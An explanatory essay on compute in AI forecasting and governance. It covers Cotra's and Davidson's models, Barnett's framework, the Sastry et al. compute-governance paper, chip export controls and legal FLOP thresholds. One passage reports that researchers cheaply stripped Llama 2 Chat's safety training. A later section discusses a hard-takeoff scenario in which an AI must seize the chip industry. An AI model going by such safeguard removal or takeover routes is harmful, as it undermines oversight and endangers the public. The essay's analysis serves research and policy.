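Cotra assumes that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which she calls optimistic. At that price, a run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would cost $300,000 trillion, thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Her forecast therefore depends on how quickly compute per dollar, algorithmic efficiency, and developers' spending grow. The model multiplies these three factors, and *Transformative AI and Compute* describes each as a curve that rises exponentially and then levels off.

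She assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after a million-fold improvement. She also sketches how chips might deliver 144 times as much compute per dollar over the next 20 years or so. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper production and from spreading development costs over more chips as designs stabilise.

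Her main evidence on algorithmic progress was OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for every anchor and applied the limits shown in the table.

Cotra's spending forecast starts low, with AlphaStar, the most expensive training run in a published paper at the time, costing roughly $1 million. She expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. She capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion.

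A rough calculation from these trends gives a date around the middle of the century. The cost of training the medium-horizon model has to fall by a factor of about 1.3 million, or 20 halvings, to reach $233 billion. If compute prices halve every 2.5 years and compute requirements halve every two, the cost halves about every 1.1 years and reaches that level in about 2043. The full model should give a later date, because spending takes time to reach the cap and the other trends slow as they approach their limits.

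These inputs deserve less confidence than the work on the brain might suggest. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. She also regarded the hardware forecast as probably the least informed part of the model. Yet higher spending had driven much more of the growth in training compute than cheaper chips had. In her cover note to *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

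### The resulting distribution

The combined model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Nearly half of the 22% chance of no transformative AI this century comes from her assumption that it won't arrive by 2100 if all six anchors are too low.

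She also ran the model with one set of inputs she considered conservative and another she considered aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. For 2100 the figures are 60%, 80% and 90%. The conservative inputs give a median of 2090, four decades later than her best guesses do. So the model supports "probably this century" much better than it supports any particular decade. In *Two Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her 2020 estimate for 2036 as roughly 15%.

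Cotra thought the model gave too much probability to the near future, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it gave too little to the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that don't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, rejects the comparison with biology altogether, while Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends it as a way to set limits on the date. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her forecast was about twenty years too late.

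### A worked timeline

A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter most. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Cotra. Suppose that transformative AI requires 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that the largest training run of 2020 used 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of 10¹¹, or about 36.5 doublings. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and the requirement falls by a factor of a, then

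years until the two meet = 36.5 / (log₂ g + log₂ a)

If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, the gap shrinks by 0.4 doublings a year. If training runs also double in size every year, the gap shrinks by 1.4 doublings a year and closes in 26 years. The table adds two faster cases. Its last column gives the cost of the final run if a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed.

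| Growth of the largest run | Fall in the requirement | Date | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | half every 2.5 years | 2046 | about $0.5 trillion |
| 4× a year | half every 2.5 years | 2035 | about $200 trillion |
| 4× a year | to a third every year | 2030 | about $0.8 trillion |

Going from twofold to fourfold growth brings the date forward by 11 years, and faster algorithmic progress by another five. The date is less sensitive to the compute requirement. A requirement ten times higher would delay it by a little over two years in the slowest case and by less than one year in the fastest.

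A forecaster can't just extend the past growth of training runs, because the runs may become unaffordable. In the slowest case, the final run would cost about 1% of US GDP in 2046, assuming GDP grows 3% a year, so Cotra's cap would just about allow it. The run in the 2035 case would cost more than the world produces in a year. Training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until then only if chips became cheaper much faster than Cotra assumed. In the 2030 case, better algorithms make the required run a thousand times smaller than in the 2035 case, but it would still cost more than twice what the cap allows.

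If runs instead grow fourfold a year until 2030 and budgets then stop rising, so that compute grows only as prices fall, the date moves from 2035 to 2046. Epoch AI's *Projecting Compute Trends* allows for this kind of slowdown by simulating 10,000 paths in which rapid growth ends at an uncertain date and compute returns to a trend associated with Moore's law.

### Automation that speeds up research

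In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a rate that she sets in advance, regardless of what AI can already do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed this assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, algorithms and hardware improve because people spend money on research. More spending brings faster progress, although each further improvement is harder to find.

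In Davidson's model, AI also automates work gradually. An AI system that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, already raises output and takes over part of AI research. That speeds up improvements in algorithms and chips and attracts more investment. Together these increase effective compute, so the next systems can automate more tasks. Cotra's model has a single threshold and omits this feedback from partly capable systems. Automated researchers might still run short of compute for their experiments, which would weaken the feedback.

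Davidson's main question is how long *takeoff* would last. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first.

A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. At the rates in the worked timeline, effective compute would take between 3.7 years (in the 2030 case) and 9.5 years (in the 2046 case) to cross the gap without any help from automation. Davidson expects a shorter takeoff than that. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he gives these probabilities:

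| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

Davidson describes these numbers as not robust, especially the first. The size of the gap is hard to check because nobody has observed AI that can do all cognitive tasks. A narrower gap would shorten the takeoff even if automation did not speed up research. Davidson's model still changes what a compute-based forecast implies for policy. If he is right, governments might have only a few years between when AI begins to affect much of the economy and when it can do nearly all cognitive work.

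### Compute as the main driver

Cotra could use compute as a proxy without showing that it causes most AI progress. In *A Compute-Based Framework for Thinking About the Future of AI* (2023), an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett defends the stronger claim that the availability of compute is the most important factor in AI progress and will probably remain so. He also responds to the arguments that data or better algorithms matter more.

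Barnett argues that compute should limit progress before data does. Because making the best use of more compute also takes more text, this can be true only if developers find enough additional material, such as images, video, simulations or text that models write themselves. Some of this material takes compute to produce, so a shortage of human writing could partly become a need for more compute. But a model may learn little from generated text unless something outside the model, such as a proof checker or the result of a game, can separate good answers from bad.

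Barnett answers that hardware may itself drive algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods largely by training trial models and comparing them, so more hardware lets them test more ideas. Some ideas also show their value only at large scale. If so, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute underestimates compute's contribution.

Barnett's argument requires compute to have been the scarcest input to AI progress, so that more chips would have sped up research but more researchers with the same chips would not have. This is hard to confirm from the field's history, because hardware, budgets and the number of researchers all grew together. The transformer counts somewhat against it, because it needed only modest compute.

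He defends compute and forecasts transformative AI earlier than Cotra does. He puts the probability of it arriving before 2043 at 47%, the same probability her model gave for 2050.

Epoch AI has also built a forecasting model, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which derives its compute requirement from scaling laws measured on actual language models rather than from biological evidence about the brain. Users choose how investment, hardware prices and algorithms will develop, and the model calculates the effective compute available each year and compares it with the requirement. The idea is that a lower loss makes a language model's writing harder to tell apart from a person's, so Epoch AI can use the scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model needs to imitate people over texts of a given length. The user still has to decide how long a text or task an AI system must handle before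 it counts as transformative, which is much the same unknown as Cotra's horizon length.

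## The case for governing AI through compute

Forecasters who treat compute as the main constraint on AI ask when somebody will be able to afford enough of it, and governments that accept the same premise can ask who should get that compute. Hwang took up the question of who should get it in 2018, when most public reports on AI mentioned hardware only to note that computers had become more powerful. He thought it also mattered who designed the chips, who made them and where.

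### From chips to the AI triad

The chip market that Hwang described had few sellers. In the third quarter of 2017, Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most machine learning ran. Nvidia designed its chips in California and paid other companies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan, which had 59% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2016, did much of that work. New competitors were unlikely because one advanced factory could cost $20 billion. A government that wanted to influence AI therefore had to deal with only a handful of companies, and it already had some of the tools to do so. The United States, for example, required a government review before anyone exported computers to certain countries if their processor performance exceeded a set level.

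Hwang also noticed that researchers were finding ways to use compute in place of data. AlphaZero had learned without records of human games, and robots could practise in simulation. If such methods spread, a company with enough chips could enter industries where it had no data, and competition would depend more on access to chips. But Hwang recognised that methods that learn from a few examples might reduce the need for compute, and that a shortage of chips would give researchers a reason to look for them. He concluded that hardware might not remain a useful point of control.

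In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan (2020) gave policymakers a simple framework that included compute. Machine-learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, so a government can try to affect any of the three. According to CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, policymakers had been giving most of their attention to data and algorithms, and people constantly compared data to oil. CSET also published a brief on each part of the semiconductor supply chain and where the United States and its allies have the most leverage over it.

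Buchanan's triad doesn't rank its three parts, so someone can use it without believing that compute drives AI progress. It also doesn't show that compute is the easiest part to control. Anyone who argues for governing AI through compute has to defend both claims.

### Importance and governability

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is very important for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and that governments can feasibly control it. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and they did not all agree with every claim or favour the same policies.

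The paper bases its case for the importance of compute on scaling laws, the growth of training compute and Sutton's essay, along with some evidence about who gets to build large models. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had received large grants from organisations that did. Even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for big orders of chips. Compute also matters after training, because serving millions of users takes thousands of chips. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running trained models made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. The paper acknowledges a bias towards finding compute important, because it looks mainly at deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other kinds of AI.

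Their argument for governability depends on four properties:

- *Detectability*: a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and storage. Buildings that can supply this much power are hard to hide, although an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what is running inside.
- *Excludability*: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
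- *Quantifiability*: inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent.
- *Supply-chain concentration*: TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property. The ratings are their own judgements.

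| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
| Supply-chain concentration | high | low | medium | medium | high |

Only the argument for importance depends on the bitter lesson. If researchers went back to writing human knowledge into their programs, data centres would still be large and TSMC would still make most of the advanced chips. Governments could still track those chips, but they would learn little about AI from doing so. Importance isn't enough by itself either. The transformer was at least as important to language models as any shipment of chips, but governments can't take back a design once it has been published.

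Governing AI through compute also requires compute to matter in a different way than Sutton claimed. He compared methods over decades, during which everyone's compute grows, whereas restricting chips works only if a developer with less compute today falls behind one with more. The policy case therefore depends on something much closer to the driver claim than to the method claim.

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating how people use AI but not how it is developed, as governments do with most products, would not prevent the worst harms. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so regulators could not find every copy, and someone who stole a model would have no reason to follow the rules. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model is used. For instance, a user who has a model design a new pathogen can share the design with anyone. Training is a better point to intervene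 because it happens in fewer places and needs much more hardware.

Proponents of governing AI through compute compare chips to uranium, which is also hard to produce and useful for both good and harmful purposes. The chip supply chain is easier to control in that fewer companies are involved. Each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. But chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. A more serious difference is that instructions for a nuclear weapon are of little use without the material, whereas someone who obtains a trained model can skip the expensive training.

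### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues propose using compute for three purposes. It can give governments *visibility*, by showing who is developing advanced AI. It can change the *allocation* of resources, and so influence which systems get built and how soon. It can also help with *enforcement*, by stopping people from breaking rules or penalising them when they do. They describe several mechanisms for each purpose, many of them as sketches that need more research.

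An international chip registry would let governments see who holds advanced AI chips. Each chip would get an identifier that is hard to remove or copy, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a common ledger. Auditors could then compare the ledger with the chips in a data centre and find out who had diverted any that were missing. The registry would work only because so few factories make these chips, and a smuggler can't easily build another to make unregistered ones. It would not record how owners use their chips, so governments would also need reports from cloud companies or some way to check workloads without reading private data.

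One proposal for allocating compute is a reserve that would work somewhat like a central bank. One government or a group of them would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then decide how quickly to release them. For example, officials might review the risks every six months. If they thought AI was advancing too quickly for society to adapt, they might fill half of each order and hold back the rest until the next review. Meanwhile, they could rent out the withheld chips for graphics or low-risk projects to recover some of the cost. Unlike a simple limit on production, a reserve would preserve the incentive to build chip factories. But it would give a few officials power over an entire field, and the stored chips would lose value as newer ones came out.

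A cap on the connections between chips is the enforcement mechanism closest to a training limit. Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. A manufacturer could design chips to communicate at full speed with a fixed group of others and only slowly with everything else. Small groups would work normally, but nobody could join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model efficiently. A government could then sell these chips to buyers it doesn't fully trust. The paper called enforcement built into chips highly speculative, and no one had established what speed limit would stop large training runs without disrupting other work.

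### The limits that the authors concede

Sastry and colleagues say that governing compute works best when a given ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Better algorithms and cheaper chips are weakening the first two conditions, and the third may weaken if developers learn to split a training run across several smaller sites.

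They reply that this matters less for the most advanced models. Each year more people can afford to train a model as good as GPT-4, but the best model of that year may still need an amount of compute that only a few companies have. Governing compute would then mainly delay the wide availability of an ability, and governments would have to use that time to prepare defences. This answer holds only while more compute keeps producing better models. The approach also offers little protection against an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, because a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model appears.

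Some dangerous models may need too little compute for rules about large clusters to catch them. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Such rules would also miss cheap changes made to a model after training. Researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

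Trying to withhold chips also gives people a reason to get around the controls. Buyers can smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud or link many weaker ones, and a country that loses access has more reason to build its own supply chain. Monitoring is also risky, because reports on who is training what would be valuable to spies, and governments could use their powers over compute to invade privacy or favour powerful companies.

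The paper therefore proposes exempting consumer hardware and small-scale AI. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so narrow rules would leave nearly all computing unaffected. It also proposes using compute controls only for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and reviewing the controls at least once a year.

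### US chip export controls

The United States had begun to withhold AI chips from China more than a year before Sastry and colleagues wrote. The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, was 4,800 or more. Multiplying by bit length lets regulators compare chips that use different levels of precision. The rule also restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips, because China could otherwise have produced its own.

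Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections. On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed from the test. The limit of 4,800 now applied to *total processing performance*, which it calculates as

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840, more than three times the limit. The 2023 rule also covered some slower chips with high performance for their size, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many small chips. It was more lenient toward gaming chips. In December 2024, the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

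The Biden administration's last major step was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which extended its export controls on chips to most of the world. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The framework also used a compute threshold to control models, requiring licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and in July the Washington security policy think tank CNAS (2025) described it as "now rescinded".

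The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China. Chips above the 2023 limit of 4,800 still need a licence, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against granting one with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the same measure of performance and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has better memory, qualifies for this review. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States and may send China no more than half as many of each chip as they sell to American customers.

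CNAS (2026) objected in May that chip exports to China increase the compute the Chinese government can use against American interests, while American AI companies can't get enough chips. It recommended checking where chips are located and tightening the controls on high-bandwidth memory.

Members of Congress have proposed bills to close other gaps, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews several of these bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, and it comes closest of the bills to the technical enforcement that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control access to chips through the cloud. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. The MATCH Act aims to get allied countries to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment.

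Export controls depend on compute being both important and governable. They are also crudely targeted. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can't see what a buyer will do with a chip, so the controls target countries and organisations, which stops harmless research too.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold doesn't require anyone to withhold chips. Sastry and colleagues treat it as a separate use of compute, since regulators could base the same legal duties on a model's test results if the tests were good enough. A threshold depends on the proxy claim and on a way to count operations, but it would work just as well if a hundred companies made AI chips.

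President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold for AI developers in the United States. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100 chips. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

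No publicly known model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote, although one biological model appeared to exceed the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about twice the compute of the 10²⁶ threshold.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under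 the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026.

Because the threshold creates only a presumption, a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its number of users or benchmark results. The Act's preamble includes compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model. This settles for European law what counts as training compute on these two points, which trackers of training compute have treated differently.

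California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the old federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

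New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by *distillation*, or training on a frontier model's outputs, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The final version replaced the $100 million test with California's test of $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also adopted a frontier law.

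| Measure | Compute line | Additional test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models) | none | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | developer can rebut the presumption | duties apply |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | in force |
| New York | 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $500 million | takes effect January 2027 |

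The revenue tests matter more as compute gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues wrote that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, too much for a university or start-up, but their calculation used GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On the same assumptions (H100s at 30% utilisation and $5.60 an hour), a run of 10²⁶ would have cost about $520 million in early 2024. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2023, the cost will fall to about $70 million by early 2029. Many more developers could then exceed the threshold, but California's heavier duties would still apply only to large companies. The European Commission can also amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes.

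## Where the premise is stated and where it is assumed

Anyone who uses the price of a training run to forecast when advanced AI will arrive, or who sets a legal threshold in FLOP, has to believe that compute matters a good deal. Some authors cite Sutton's essay as evidence for this. Others openly assume it and base the assumption on something else, such as biology. The belief can also be built into a step in a calculation or a number in a law without argument.

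The table sorts the main texts by whether they state the premise or assume it. It includes Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, in which Matthew Barnett defends the driver claim, and the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's work on takeoff.

| Treatment of the premise | Text | Claim needed | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites Sutton | Sevilla and colleagues | proxy | compute as "a quantifiable proxy for the progress of ML research" | Sutton and five other works on scaling |
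| Cites Sutton | Barnett, for Epoch AI | driver | compute is "the most important factor that determines progress in AI" | history, and comparisons with data and algorithms |
| Cites Sutton | Sastry and colleagues | proxy and lever | compute is "one of the most reliable indicators" of a system's potential impact | scaling laws, Sutton, and who has built large models |
| Assumes it openly | Cotra | timing | "we should assume on priors" a model that computes about as much as a brain | biology and scaling experiments |
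| Assumes it openly | Davidson, *Takeoff speeds report* | timing, and a limit on running copies | chip supply "will be the key bottleneck of how many AIs we run" | expected demand for chips |
| Assumes it openly | EU AI Act | proxy | regulators presume "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP | a developer can offer evidence against it |
| Applies it as a rule | US Executive Order 14110 | proxy | a reporting duty above 10²⁶ operations | the duty applied without further evidence |

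None of these texts could manage with the method claim alone, which is the only one Sutton made.

### From a relationship to a proxy

Sevilla and colleagues begin by asking what machine learning will be able to do in a decade. They name compute, data and algorithms as the fundamental factors, and study compute because it is the easiest to quantify. They then cite Sutton and five other works as pointing out a relationship between AI capabilities and scale. In the next sentence, which starts with "Therefore", they conclude that compute can serve as a proxy for the field's progress.

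The citations don't quite establish that compute is a good proxy for capability. One quantity is a good proxy for a related one only when everything else that affects the second either stays the same or moves with the first. Lorry traffic, for example, is related to the size of an economy, but an economist who counted only lorries would miss a country's move into software. Neither Sutton's histories nor scaling studies of a single kind of model can show that compute meets this condition.

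Sevilla and colleagues claim only modest implications, though. Their proxy is for the progress of a research field, whereas a regulator with a compute threshold needs to know about one model. They also end by hoping that their data will help others understand how much of recent progress scale has driven. They therefore leave that question open, and their record of training compute is useful whatever the answer is.

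### From history to the main cause

Barnett's argument depends more on Sutton. He observes that nearly all the most impressive AI systems of the previous decade, such as AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, used compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980. He then cites Sutton for a broader pattern in which researchers looked for the right theory of intelligence, but impressive results repeatedly came only after computing had become cheap enough for simple, "blind" techniques to work.

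This is decent evidence that the systems needed cheap computing. But GPT-4 was also impossible in 1980 because there was no internet full of text to train it on and no transformer. The same reasoning applies to data and algorithms as to compute, so it can't rank the three by importance. At this stage, Barnett claims only that compute played "a key role" in past progress, and he argues for the ranking separately.

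For data, he starts from the Chinchilla result that a developer with 100 times the compute needs only about ten times the text, and infers that compute will usually be the tighter limit. The growth of demand alone doesn't establish this, because even slow-growing demand can overtake a supply that barely grows. But he also has an estimate that low-quality internet text could sustain dataset growth until at least 2030 and possibly until 2050.

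Barnett also suspects that hardware itself drives algorithmic progress. Researchers have found that better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware to progress in several fields, including chess engines, mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. He argues that this similarity would be a coincidence if algorithms improved through theoretical insight, whereas growth in hardware would explain both contributions if it also drove algorithmic progress.

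But growing budgets and research staff could also explain both, and the three examples come from outside deep learning, so the pattern may not hold there. Barnett calls his conclusion speculative and recommends adopting it "only tentatively". The essay's opening summary, where most readers will see the claim, omits this warning.

Barnett uses the premise to argue against a *hard takeoff*, as well as to forecast dates. In a hard takeoff, which some writers on AI risk expect, a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Barnett reports that researchers at Epoch AI give this a probability below 20%. One of his main reasons is that, if chips limit progress more than talent does, a system that starts without power could hardly race ahead before taking over the semiconductor industry. A reader who rejects the driver claim therefore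 loses one reason to worry less about a hard takeoff.

### Whether scaling laws quantify the lesson

Sastry and colleagues retell Sutton's history in a paragraph and describe such observations as "anecdotal and qualitative". They then turn to scaling laws for numbers, calling them "a way of quantifying Sutton's 'Bitter Lesson'". They add in the same sentence that the laws show the importance of algorithmic innovation, because better architectures and training methods have steeper curves.

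Scaling laws quantify only half of the lesson, because each describes a single kind of model. Sutton compares two kinds of method, so a full test would need a second curve for systems with hand-built knowledge. Suppose that the error of the hand-built system is A / C^a and the error of the general one is B / C^b, where C is compute as a multiple of what is available today. The general system starts out worse (B is larger than A) but improves faster (b is larger than a). It catches up when

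C = (B / A)^(1 / (b − a))

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 can stand in for b, while the other numbers here are only illustrative. If the general system starts with 1.5 times the hand-built system's error, and the hand-built system has an exponent of 0.03, compute must grow about 640 million-fold before the general system has the lower error. If the hand-built system's exponent is 0.01, compute must grow about 25,000-fold. Growth on these scales takes about 13 and 6 years if compute grows fivefold a year, or about 58 and 29 years if it doubles every two years. So even a reader who fully accepts the lesson can't tell from the general system's curve alone whether "ultimately" means a few years or several decades.

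Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that their focus on deep learning "admittedly biases our analysis toward the conclusion that compute is important", but they think deep learning's predominance justifies the focus. That seems reasonable for a law about the models of the next few years, but it helps much less in judging whether compute would still matter if researchers changed their approach.

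The policy case in Sastry and colleagues' paper doesn't depend much on Sutton's essay, because their evidence about who could build large language models bears directly on the lever claim. Their wording of the proxy claim matters more. They say that compute is a reliable indicator "all else equal", but regulators have to compare models from developers who use different data and methods.

### Forecasters who announce the assumption

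The premise is older than Sutton's essay, and forecasters have had their own reasons for adopting it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the visual summary of Cotra's model, says she treats compute as "a key bottleneck to AI progress". Karnofsky goes further on his blog, Cold Takes, writing that her model "acts as if" compute availability were the only major blocker, though he adds that it probably isn't.

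These descriptions give different meanings to the date when a training run becomes affordable. That date is roughly when transformative AI arrives if compute is the only major blocker, but if compute is one bottleneck among several, it is only when one obstacle disappears. Karnofsky's "acts as if" lets one use the stronger assumption without believing it, much as an engineer might ignore air resistance in a first calculation. The engineer knows that a real ball will fall more slowly, whereas the error in Cotra's model could make the forecast either too early or too late.

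Cotra also reaches something close to the method claim through her own argument. Developers train neural networks with *stochastic gradient descent*, a hand-written procedure that adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. It needs far more experience than a person does, and researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. Cotra therefore thinks they are unlikely to hand-design an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. She expects *meta-learning* instead, in which the training process finds a model with a better way of learning.

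Meta-learning fits Sutton's advice to build in the means of discovery, but it makes Cotra's forecast later because it may require a long effective horizon. The method claim therefore doesn't by itself favour early dates, since it can equally imply that the general method will need a very large amount of compute.

Meta-learning had had only limited success when Cotra wrote in 2020. Under her hypothesis, and assuming that data was not the problem, "the implicit explanation" was that models were too small, that the training tasks were too short, or both. Fixing either would require more compute. Researchers might instead have lacked the right idea, and the evidence available in 2020 couldn't settle which explanation was correct. Cotra did attach a number to hers, estimating that it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person. Developers have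 since trained language models with more compute than that, but largely to predict text, so the results don't test her estimate directly.

She is more definite about work that divides into short, repetitive pieces, such as customer service calls or routine programming. She thinks that large models trained with techniques very similar to those of 2020 could automate more than 5% of paid human work, or make it much more efficient. She specifies the methods, the kind of work and a minimum share, so people can check this version of the premise.

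In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes that chip supply will limit the number of AI systems in use, because he expects AI to add trillions of dollars to the economy and demand for chips to rise accordingly. He imagines an AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks but could replace hardly anyone, because there are only enough chips to run one copy. None of the five claims covers this point exactly. A sceptic could consider training compute a poor guide to ability and still agree with Davidson, since every running copy needs hardware.

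### Conversions and legal numbers

The premise is harder to notice when an author infers how much work a computer can do from how many operations it performs. Davidson estimates that anyone could run a human brain for about $10 an hour, because the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s costs about $1 an hour to rent. This price for the brain's operations is also the price of its work only if software can get as much out of each operation as a brain does. Davidson uses the figure to argue that, once AI can do a task at all, it will soon do it more cheaply than a person, though he allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

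Barnett makes a similar conversion but states the premise as a condition. He calculates that if software became as economically useful as the brain per operation, investing about 45% of economic output in new hardware would raise growth above 30% a year, even if the price of compute stopped falling. A reader can accept this calculation and still doubt that anyone will write such software.

Legal thresholds impose obligations based on the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can at least contest the assumption behind the EU's presumption. Officials may have had good reasons for the number in the 2023 executive order, but the reporting duty applied whether or not those reasons were right. The export rule of October 2022 used chip speed as a threshold in the same way, and it relied on the lever claim to connect that speed with what a buyer might train.

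### Overlapping authors

These texts are not independent sources. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the study of compute trends by Sevilla and colleagues and the governance paper by Sastry and colleagues. The governance paper takes its graphs of training compute from that study and from Epoch AI's data. Sevilla and his co-authors also thank Girish Sastry, Haydn Belfield and Markus Anderljung, who later became primary authors of the governance paper. The study states that cutting-edge research "has become synonymous with access to large compute budgets", and the governance paper, published two years later, makes much the same claim about frontier AI development.

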